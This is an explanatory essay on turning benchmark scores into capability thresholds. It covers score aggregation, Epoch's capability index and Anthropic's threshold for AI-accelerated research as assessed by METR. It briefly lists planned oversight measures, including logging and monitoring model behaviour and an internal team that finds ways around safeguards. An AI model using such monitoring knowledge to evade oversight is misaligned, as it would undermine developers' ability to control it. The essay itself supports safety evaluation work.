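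Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, and averaging also uses the sizes of the scores. Averaging breaks the third condition as stated, because a change in the size of a score can reorder two models even if every test still ranks them the same way. But it meets the other three conditions and a looser version of the third, in which the order of two models depends only on those two models' scores. For example, A's average of 61.7 is higher than B's 54.3 whether or not C exists. Averaging does assume that scores on different tests are comparable, and the change to Test 1's scale showed that this is a substantial assumption. A developer can also break the looser condition by accident if it converts each score into a percentage of the best model's score before averaging. A new best model then changes the results of all the older models and may change the order of two of them.

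Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to level thresholds with fixed cut-offs. The "any test" rule judges model A only by A's own scores, so it doesn't matter if the tests rank the models in a circle. Citing the theorem as proof that capability thresholds must be arbitrary is therefore a mistake. It applies to comparison thresholds that rely on votes among tests, such as a rule that calls a new model more capable if it beats the old one on most benchmarks. That rule can't produce a circle with only two models, but it can when a developer applies it to a series of releases, because each model could beat the one before while the last loses to the first.

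Circles are also impossible if the tests' rankings are sufficiently alike. Mathematicians call a collection of rankings that never produces a circle a Condorcet domain. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a work on benchmarks with several criteria, cites research on such collections. A developer can check whether a particular evaluation suite has this property.

### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

If all the tests in a suite rank the models identically, dropping one of them leaves the overall order as it was. The suite is stable, but the extra tests add little. In the three-model example the tests disagree completely, and the average becomes very sensitive to the choice of tests:

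| Tests used | Order by average | Models at 60 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All three | A, C, B | A |
| 1 and 2 | A, B, C | A and B |
| 1 and 3 | A, C, B | A |
| 2 and 3 | C, B, A | None |

Zhang and Hardt studied this trade-off in real benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They treated models as candidates and tasks as voters, and measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the order of the models differs between its tasks. They also measured how far the overall ranking could move after changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding other models to a benchmark that combines rankings. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to these changes. They found the same pattern in benchmarks that combine scores, to which Arrow's theorem does not apply. For those benchmarks, they changed how tasks were scored instead of adding models.

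Developers of safety tests have good reason to want a diverse suite, because a narrow one could miss a dangerous skill. If Zhang and Hardt are right, developers should expect thorough testing to make overall rankings unstable, so an unstable ranking is poor evidence that the suite is bad.

A developer may still be able to get a steadier ranking without narrowing the suite. Zhang and Hardt, working with Dominguez-Olmedo, later found that rankings agree far more once every model has trained on the tasks. This suggests that some of the apparent diversity among tasks comes from differences in how much each model has trained on them.

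### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Averages also mislead when scores are missing. If nobody had given Model A the third test, its average would be 70 instead of 61.7, because that score was its lowest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, faces this problem with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI combines 41 benchmarks, and a model does not have to take all of them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded the paper.

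Epoch AI compares the idea to chess ratings. Every model has one number for its capability, much as a player has a rating, and every benchmark has one number for its difficulty, as a chess puzzle might. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links the three with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

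A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, so comparing them shows the effect of the slope.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
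| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of each benchmark's curve, a gain of ten percentage points on WeirdML therefore indicates more than twice as large a capability gain on the ECI scale as the same gain on ARC-AGI. A simple average would count the two as equal progress.

Epoch's program estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that would make the observed scores likely. It leaves out missing scores rather than counting them as zero or as average. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the program can compare models that were tested on different ones.

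Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1 and the first has a difficulty of 140. Model D scores 50% on the first, so its capability is 140. It scores 27% on the second, so that benchmark's difficulty is 150. Model E has taken only the second benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 150. Model F has taken only the first and scores 38%, so its capability is 135. This puts E 15 points above F, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that E would score 73% on the first benchmark, which it never took. With real data the scores conflict, so the program finds values that fit them all approximately.

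The prediction for E assumes that one number captures a model's capability, an assumption that Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls "over-simplified". If E's developer had trained it mainly for tasks like those in the second benchmark, 73% could be far too high. Gaps in the data may also favour some models, because developers can choose which results to publish. To counter this, Epoch AI includes results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not the model did well. It also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it gives a model an ECI.

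The scale has no natural units, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and sets every other value relative to those two. Because the program fits all the data together, a model's ECI can shift slightly when Epoch adds other models or benchmarks, even if the model's own results stay the same. If a developer set a level threshold in ECI points, a model near the cut-off could therefore cross it without any new evidence about that model. The developer could prevent this by freezing the data and the fitted difficulties on a given date.

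### What the Bayesian revision changed

Epoch AI replaced its estimation method in November 2026 (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The older method, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, chose the values that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. A gap of five percentage points counted equally on every benchmark. The new method estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives less weight to the noisy ones. It also assumes that scores near 0% or 100% are less noisy than scores in the middle of the range.

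A Bayesian fit produces a distribution of plausible values for each model, whereas the older method estimated a single best value. Epoch now publishes the mean of that distribution and a range that contains the true value with 90% probability, if the statistical model is right. Epoch can also estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. This is more informative than checking whether two models' ranges overlap, because both ranges depend on the same uncertain benchmark difficulties, and those shared errors largely cancel in a direct comparison.

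Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The scores of models stronger than GPT-4 shifted by only about one point on average.

For a comparison threshold, the 72% figure is more useful than a bare ranking because it shows how uncertain the ranking is. There is a 28% chance that Opus 5.5 is the more capable model, and a policy whose only criterion is "more capable" doesn't specify how much doubt is acceptable.

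Even the 99% figure applies only to general capability as these benchmarks measure it. Barry and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026) had compared the same two models in September. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. To get scores for one field, Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used this method and found that most generations of Claude models did better on software than their general scores would suggest. Adding more software benchmarks to the general index would therefore tend to raise Claude's score relative to its rivals'.

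The choice of benchmarks matters even more for dangerous skills. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. Epoch also warns that highly specialised models may score low on the general index despite being very capable in their own field. A general index is a poor guide to whether a particular model can break into a network, but it suits questions about the overall pace of progress, for which Anthropic uses its own version, the AECI.

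The revised method cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on this choice. Under the formula, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI alone implies an ECI of about 178, while 99% implies about 167. A model's other scores dilute the effect, but a model with several perfect scores could still rise or fall because of the value chosen to replace 100%, which has nothing to do with its ability.

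Other general indexes use fixed weights and give somewhat different results. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 in September, with Astra six points ahead of Sol. But OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* quotes another assessment on that index, which described Astra's performance as similar to Sol's. A policy that required a new safety analysis when a model led Sol by at least five points would have triggered one after the first assessment but not after the second.

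### From success rates to capability levels

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), describes how to measure a model's level in a single dangerous skill instead of its general capability. Testers prepare several tasks at each level of difficulty and run each task more than once. They plot the success rate at each level as a curve and find the difficulty at which the curve falls to a rate they chose beforehand, such as 10%. That difficulty is the model's capability level for the skill.

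Suppose two models have these success rates:

| Difficulty level | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 35% | 60% |
| 4 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 2% | 0% |

If testers draw straight lines between the points, G's success rate falls to 10% at level 4.2 and H's at 3.9. With a required rate of 50%, G reaches level 2.7 and H reaches 3.2. The ranking reverses for the same reason that METR's 50% and 80% time horizons can rank models differently. If the danger begins at level 4, G has crossed the threshold at the 10% rate and H has not. At the 50% rate, neither has. Under Irregular's procedure, testers still have to choose a required rate, but they must do so before they see the curve. Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information.

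Epoch infers a task's difficulty from how AI models perform, so a task is hard on the ECI scale if models tend to fail it, even if people find it easy. Irregular's testers have to define difficulty beforehand, which lets them tie a level to the skill an attacker would need. A safety policy can therefore use a capability level of 4 to refer to a degree of attacker skill, which an ECI of 160 does not indicate. Testing other models also cannot change a model's capability level.

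Epoch's method works better when data are patchy, because Irregular's method needs results at every relevant level. Irregular's method also depends on how well testers judge difficulty. If they place an easy task at level 4, a weak model may appear dangerous. A curve that rises again at a higher level is a sign of such mistakes, and it could cross the required rate more than once.

### Matching the rule to the threat

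The right way to combine the scores or levels for each skill depends on how an attack would work. If any one skill is enough to cause the harm, "any test" is the natural rule. Imagine that the three tests in the first example measure three separate ways of disabling a power grid. Model A would then be dangerous because it scored 90 on the first test, despite its low scores on the other two. An average would hide the danger if the developer added enough tests that A fails.

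If the model must carry out every step in an attack chain, "every test" fits better. A model that excels at breaking into a network but cannot move beyond the first computer would not complete the attack. Irregular gives the example of an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks on its own. For that agent, skill at spear-phishing (deceptive messages aimed at particular people) is irrelevant by itself, but the risk "changes dramatically" if the model also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines.

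Most threats mix the two patterns, because an attacker can choose between several routes and each route has several steps. Irregular therefore lists the minimum requirements for each route and counts a model as posing the risk if it meets all the requirements of at least one. In the three-model example, suppose one route needs the skills in Tests 1 and 2, and another needs those in Tests 2 and 3. With a cut-off of 60, Model B can follow the first route and the other models can follow neither, so this method identifies B as the risk, whereas averaging the scores picked out Model A.

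Requiring high scores on every test is dangerous when the tests include steps that the attacker can manage without help. Gekker and colleagues use the case of software developers who attack critical infrastructure from inside the organisation that employs them. These people already know how to program and know their target, so a model's weakness at programming or at researching the target from outside would not protect anyone. The paper recommends concentrating on the skills that make a critical difference, such as those needed to get past the points where attackers now get stuck. The same applies to OpenAI's five stages of creating a biological threat. If a group could manage four stages alone, a model that helped only with the fifth would let it complete the chain, but the model would stay below a threshold that required high scores on all five.

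Separate cut-offs can also misjudge a chain of steps. Suppose scores are percentage chances of success and the steps are independent. A model that scores exactly 60 on each of three steps passes the "every test" rule and completes the chain 22% of the time (0.6³). A model that scores 100, 100 and 30 fails the rule but completes the chain 30% of the time. Multiplying the scores would rank these two models correctly. With ten steps, a 90% chance on each gives a 35% chance of completing them all. But real steps are rarely independent, and an attacker who can retry failed steps will succeed more often than this calculation predicts.

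Errors also accumulate as a suite grows. If each of ten tests has an independent 5% chance of wrongly placing a harmless model above the cut-off, an "any test" rule produces a false trigger about 40% of the time. If each test has the same independent chance of wrongly placing a dangerous model below the cut-off, an "every test" rule misses that model just as often. A developer that adds tests to a suite may therefore need to change the individual cut-offs.

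One way to avoid much of this is to test the whole chain at once. The *Cyber Weapon Index*, from the American consultancy Booz Allen, includes a score for how far a model gets through a complete intrusion on its own, from first access to full control of a network. A model that cannot manage an essential step gets no further, so nobody has to choose how to combine the steps. But the index then averages that score with another for finding flaws in software without the source code. A model that scored 90 for finding flaws and 10 for the intrusion would average 50, the same as a model that scored 50 on both. The average may be useful for tracking general progress in hacking, but deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold would require the two scores separately. The first model could be a serious danger if used by a skilled hacker who needs only the flaw, while the second might be more useful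 to an attacker who wants the model to do all the work.

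## A threshold that rests on an index: Anthropic's test for accelerated AI research

A rate threshold is a limit on how fast capabilities improve over a series of models. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes one. The company crosses it if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, and plausibly does so because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic and METR, which reviewed its evidence, measure the pace partly by drawing a line through index scores. By November 2026, the main estimates were just under twice the earlier pace. METR could move its estimate well above or below that figure by changing assumptions, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

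### How Anthropic defines a doubling

The threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or "dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic looks only at AI research, and it can cross the threshold in either of two ways. It meets the level threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. To meet the rate threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", and it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering rather than to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.

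A doubled rate means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate would make it grow roughly 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research input does not necessarily produce progress twice as fast.

The current rate must be double each of two baselines. The most natural reading is that one baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations:

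current rate ≥ 2 × max(expected rate without AI, fastest past rate without AI).

Suppose the fastest past rate was 15 index points a year. If the easy improvements have run out and researchers without AI would now manage only 10, a current rate of 24 does not cross Anthropic's threshold, because it is 2.4 times the rate expected without AI but only 1.6 times the past rate. If extra computing power would have raised the rate to 18 without AI, a current rate of 30 does not cross it either, because it is double the past rate but only 1.7 times the expected one.

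Anthropic settled the first of these cases when it reworded the threshold on July 8, 2026. It reasoned that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may well continue at the same pace. The threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development. For the same reason, the rule requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

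The wording leaves several choices to whoever applies it. Anthropic does not specify which index to use, or whether "AI progress" means progress in its own models or across the industry. The policy sets a minimum of three model generations for the past rate, but does not specify how long the faster rate must last or how sure Anthropic must be. Because the policy uses the word "expect", the company can cross the threshold based on a forecast, before any measured rate reaches 2.

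### How an analyst reads a rate from the AECI

The AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, draws partly on the company's own test results and includes its unreleased models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspects that the index relies heavily on programming tasks for AI agents. If so, a burst of progress in programming would look like a general one.

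To measure acceleration, an analyst plots each model's score against a date, chooses the point at which the trend may have changed, and fits a line on either side. The acceleration is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. The analyst also has to decide which date to use, because an unreleased model has no launch date. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an account of METR's work, that one useful date is the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees.

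An invented series shows how much the other decisions matter. Suppose a developer's four models score 120 at the start, 137 after 12 months, 141 after 18 months and 167 after 30 months. The score rises by 17 points a year at first, then by 8, then by 26. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses straight lines between points instead of fitted lines.

| Analyst's choice | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
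|---|---|---|---|
| Break at month 18, all earlier data as the baseline | 14 | 26 | 1.9 |
| Same break, only the preceding 12 months as the baseline | 12.5 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Same break, the fastest 12 months as the baseline | 17 | 26 | 1.5 |
| Break at month 12 | 17 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Break at month 18, last model replaced by a released one that scored 160 at month 28 | 14 | 23 | 1.6 |

The original four models have the same scores in every row, but the developer crosses a threshold of 2 in only one. The third row, where the ratio is 1.5, fits Anthropic's wording best, provided those 12 months contain enough model generations to count.

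An error in a single score can also change the ratio. On Epoch AI's public index, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3, with a range of 129.9 to 138.7. In the invented series, raising the last model's score by just 2 points raises the later rate to 28 and the ratio to exactly 2. Such errors affect a line fitted through many models less than a line between two, but one developer does not release very many models in a year.

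The ratio also depends on the scale. Adding 10 points to every score, or doubling every score, leaves it unchanged. But if each point above 141 counted as 1.1 points, the later rate would be 28.6 and the ratio would pass 2. If each counted as 0.6 points, the ratio would fall to 1.1. Either change keeps every model in the same rank. The developer could adjust a level threshold for such a change by moving the cut-off along with the scores, but a rate threshold compares distances on different parts of the scale, so its result can change. The ECI has no natural units, so whether ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten points lower down is partly a matter of assumption.

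### What Anthropic found in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on August 14 and covers the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The reworded threshold was then a week old. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic concluded that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

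Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with "noticeably less conviction" than before, in the words of the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests built from concrete research tasks had saturated, so they could no longer show that a model was unable to do the work. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on evidence about the pace of research, which is harder to interpret.

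The private version of the report was less firm than the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

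On a baseline of 14 points a year, the difference between a factor of 1.97 and a factor of 2 is about 0.4 points a year. When Epoch changed its estimation method in November, the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 shifted by about one point on average. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a public statement that the factor is below 2 conveys more certainty than the evidence supports.

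METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because METR regards the threshold as an early warning, which should come before the danger is high.

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the same part of the February report. Anthropic had relied there on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only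 because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

### METR's estimate and the choices behind it

METR's second publication of November 5 reported its own measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks.

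The estimates in the table are METR's, as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report them, except for the fifth, which is an earlier figure from an Anthropic system card quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to the addition of recent internal models.

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
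|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 |
| The same, allowing for uncertainty in the models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Before the addition of recent internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

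The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Even without that further uncertainty, the interval includes values above and below the threshold of 2. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is at least 2 is about 37% when the curve is centred on 1.9, and about 56% when it is centred on the middle of the interval. A developer that considered a missed trigger nine times as bad as a false one would act on any chance above 10%, so either figure would be enough. Anthropic's policy has no rule for weighing the two errors, so it is reasonable both for the company to say that the evidence does not establish a doubling and for a critic to say that it does not rule one out.

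The widest range, 1.1 to 2.9, comes from the problem of scale. METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which stretches or compresses parts of the index. In the invented series, the ratio would cover the same range if a point above 141 were worth 0.6 to about 1.6 of the old points. Most of METR's alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so METR can't identify the right one through better statistics alone. It can't use the models' ranking either, because rescaling doesn't change their order.

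The choice of break can have an even larger effect when little time has passed since the break. In April 2026, soon after Mythos Preview appeared, an analyst who placed the break at Claude Opus 4.6 would have found that growth had risen from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, more than a fourfold increase. The higher rate was based on about two months of progress. Taken literally, the increase would have put Anthropic far beyond the threshold, but one unusually good model can produce such a slope without any lasting change in pace.

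A single jump remained a possible explanation for months. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could still argue that capabilities had taken one step up at Mythos and otherwise continued as before. In the invented series, a developer that normally gains 14 points a year and has one extra jump of 12 points appears to have accelerated 1.9 times over the first year. If growth then returns to 14, the two-year ratio is 1.4. Later unreleased models continued the steeper line, so including them changed the estimate and made a single jump less likely.

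Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for why the figure for all developers is only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In the first case, part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration comes from that error. But even if the figures for Anthropic and for all developers are both right, Anthropic's policy does not specify which one counts. A doubling in the company's own progress could fit the phrase "AI progress", but if the phrase refers to the whole industry, 1.4 is still well below the threshold.

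Descriptions of the baseline also differ. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa say that METR compared the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the comparison period was the previous twelve months. In the invented series, this difference alone changes the ratio from 1.9 to 2.1. Brinsa mentions a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. A baseline confined to that stretch would exaggerate the acceleration further. Anthropic's requirement to use the fastest sustained rate tends to reduce this exaggeration.

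METR based its judgement on more than the index, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. That makes it less likely that METR chose its assumptions to reach a dramatic result. But the team was not unanimous, and most of the evidence concerned tasks whose results are easy to grade. Faster progress on those tasks may not carry over fully to open-ended research, where someone has to decide which experiments are worth running.

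### Whether AI caused the acceleration

People who agree on the ratio can still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic's rule also depends on what caused the speedup. A developer could double its pace by hiring more researchers or buying more computing power, and neither would start a process in which AI improves itself ever faster.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

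The cause also seems to have changed during the year. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances that led to Mythos Preview and concluded that they had made those advances "without significant aid" from the AI models of the time, as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. If both accounts are right, the year's average of 1.9 combines an early period driven largely by people with a later one driven mostly by AI.

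METR's 80% has an awkward consequence for the claim that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, then without AI the pace would have been

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18.

The current pace is 1.6 times that figure (1.9 / 1.18). Anthropic is therefore close to double its past pace, but clearly below double the pace it would expect without AI. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall acceleration would have to reach about 2.7 for the pace to be double both baselines. This calculation assumes that METR's percentage divides up the rise in a simple way, and METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain. It also assumes that "the rate we'd expect" means the rate without significant AI help. On that reading, the separate condition that AI plausibly caused much of the doubling adds little, because if the pace is twice what it would be without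 AI, half of it already comes from AI. Anthropic may therefore have meant something looser.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has argued for a rival explanation, that the trend broke because Anthropic was late to adopt reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem at length before answering. Findings from Epoch AI would make this effect possible. Epoch compared several ways of describing AI progress since 2023 and found that separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across three measures. Reasoning models had a one-off advantage, and their line also rose about two to three times as steeply.

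A developer that moved from the slower line to the faster one would show an acceleration about as large as METR measured, even if AI did none of the research. If other developers had moved earlier, their faster progress would already be part of the baseline, which would help explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4. This objection applies to the baseline as well as the cause, because Anthropic's rule calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help. A fair estimate of that rate might have to include the period after reasoning training began. However, METR studied internal evidence about the causes and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check how well that evidence rules out a delayed gain from reasoning training, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

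Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tests the causal claim by calculating how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be. In Anthropic's example of effective compute, computing power and better methods each contribute a threefold gain a year. If computing power still grows threefold, an 81-fold gain in a year requires a 27-fold gain (3 × 3 × 3) from better methods, so methods would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times.

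New methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. A simple economic model gives the two equal importance. If experimental computing power grows no faster than before, labour in this model has to speed up by the square of the required gain, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. When Anthropic informally polled its staff, they estimated on average that its strongest internal model had sped up their work about 12-fold.

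The two figures match surprisingly well, but the match is weak confirmation. Staff answered the polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and Brinsa says METR treated the results as very loose evidence. METR had warned in its May review that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Under Cotra's calculation, anyone who doubts that AI has made researchers ten times as productive also has a reason to doubt that AI alone has doubled the pace of progress.

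### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Early in November, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra quotes the statement from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Within days, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. In it, the company again decided that it had not crossed the threshold. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic believes that it is just short of a doubling.

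Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's summary of the rule requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the reason. METR's "about twice" and "about 80%" appear to satisfy both conditions. But the summary leaves out the rule's other baseline, the rate of progress Anthropic would expect now without AI, and METR's central figures fall short on that baseline.

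Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the system card's verdicts on biological weapons and misalignment but objected to its verdict on accelerated AI research, citing METR's estimate of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz also complains more broadly that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data for each threshold and then decides by feel. The dispute partly supports this complaint, because the policy does not say how strictly Anthropic should apply the threshold of 2. An estimate of 1.9 falls below the threshold if the number is exact, but is effectively a doubling if the number only marks a rough region of danger.

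The argument that the threshold has been crossed is stronger if it relies on the word "expect" rather than on what METR measured. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right and the pace is already around 1.9, it is hard to see why Anthropic would not expect a doubling against the historical baseline. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it is uncertain about the future pace, or that it does not expect to double the pace it would have had without AI. But neither answer would support a confident statement that the threshold remains out of reach, and METR's word "plausible" describes the evidence better.

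### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot repeat most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's reports, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

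According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Without it, the public must rely mainly on the AECI, but METR's estimate from that index changes greatly with the analyst's assumptions. Full publication might not end the dispute. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

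Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR noted that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

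### What a crossing would set off

If Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold, its policy calls for several measures:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers
- comprehensive logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including examination of its internal workings
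- an internal team that finds ways around the safeguards better than all participants in its public bug bounty programmes combined
- risk reports on the progress of this work, reviewed by at least one independent outsider

Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole. A developer at this threshold should make a strong case that even its chief executive and the engineers with the most access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that states could not do so by stealing them. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if other developers do not.

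Crossing the threshold would also make outside review mandatory in some cases. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses this threshold. When a risk report covers such a model and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must receive a nearly complete version of the report and publish an assessment. Until Anthropic reaches that conclusion, it can generally choose whether to arrange such a review, unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Anthropic sometimes arranges one voluntarily, as METR's November work shows, so deciding that a model crosses the threshold has less immediate effect.

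The strictest consequences depend on competitors' progress and safeguards. If Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or "will imminently develop" one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall protection, delaying its own work until it does. Otherwise, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one.

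The first of these commitments could apply before Anthropic formally crosses the threshold, since Anthropic used the word "imminently" with investors. Whether it does depends on how close other developers are, which Anthropic has to judge largely from the models they release. This is difficult to judge. For example, an outsider who saw only the released Claude models could have mistaken a lasting acceleration for a single jump.

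## Trigger decisions made by expert judgement

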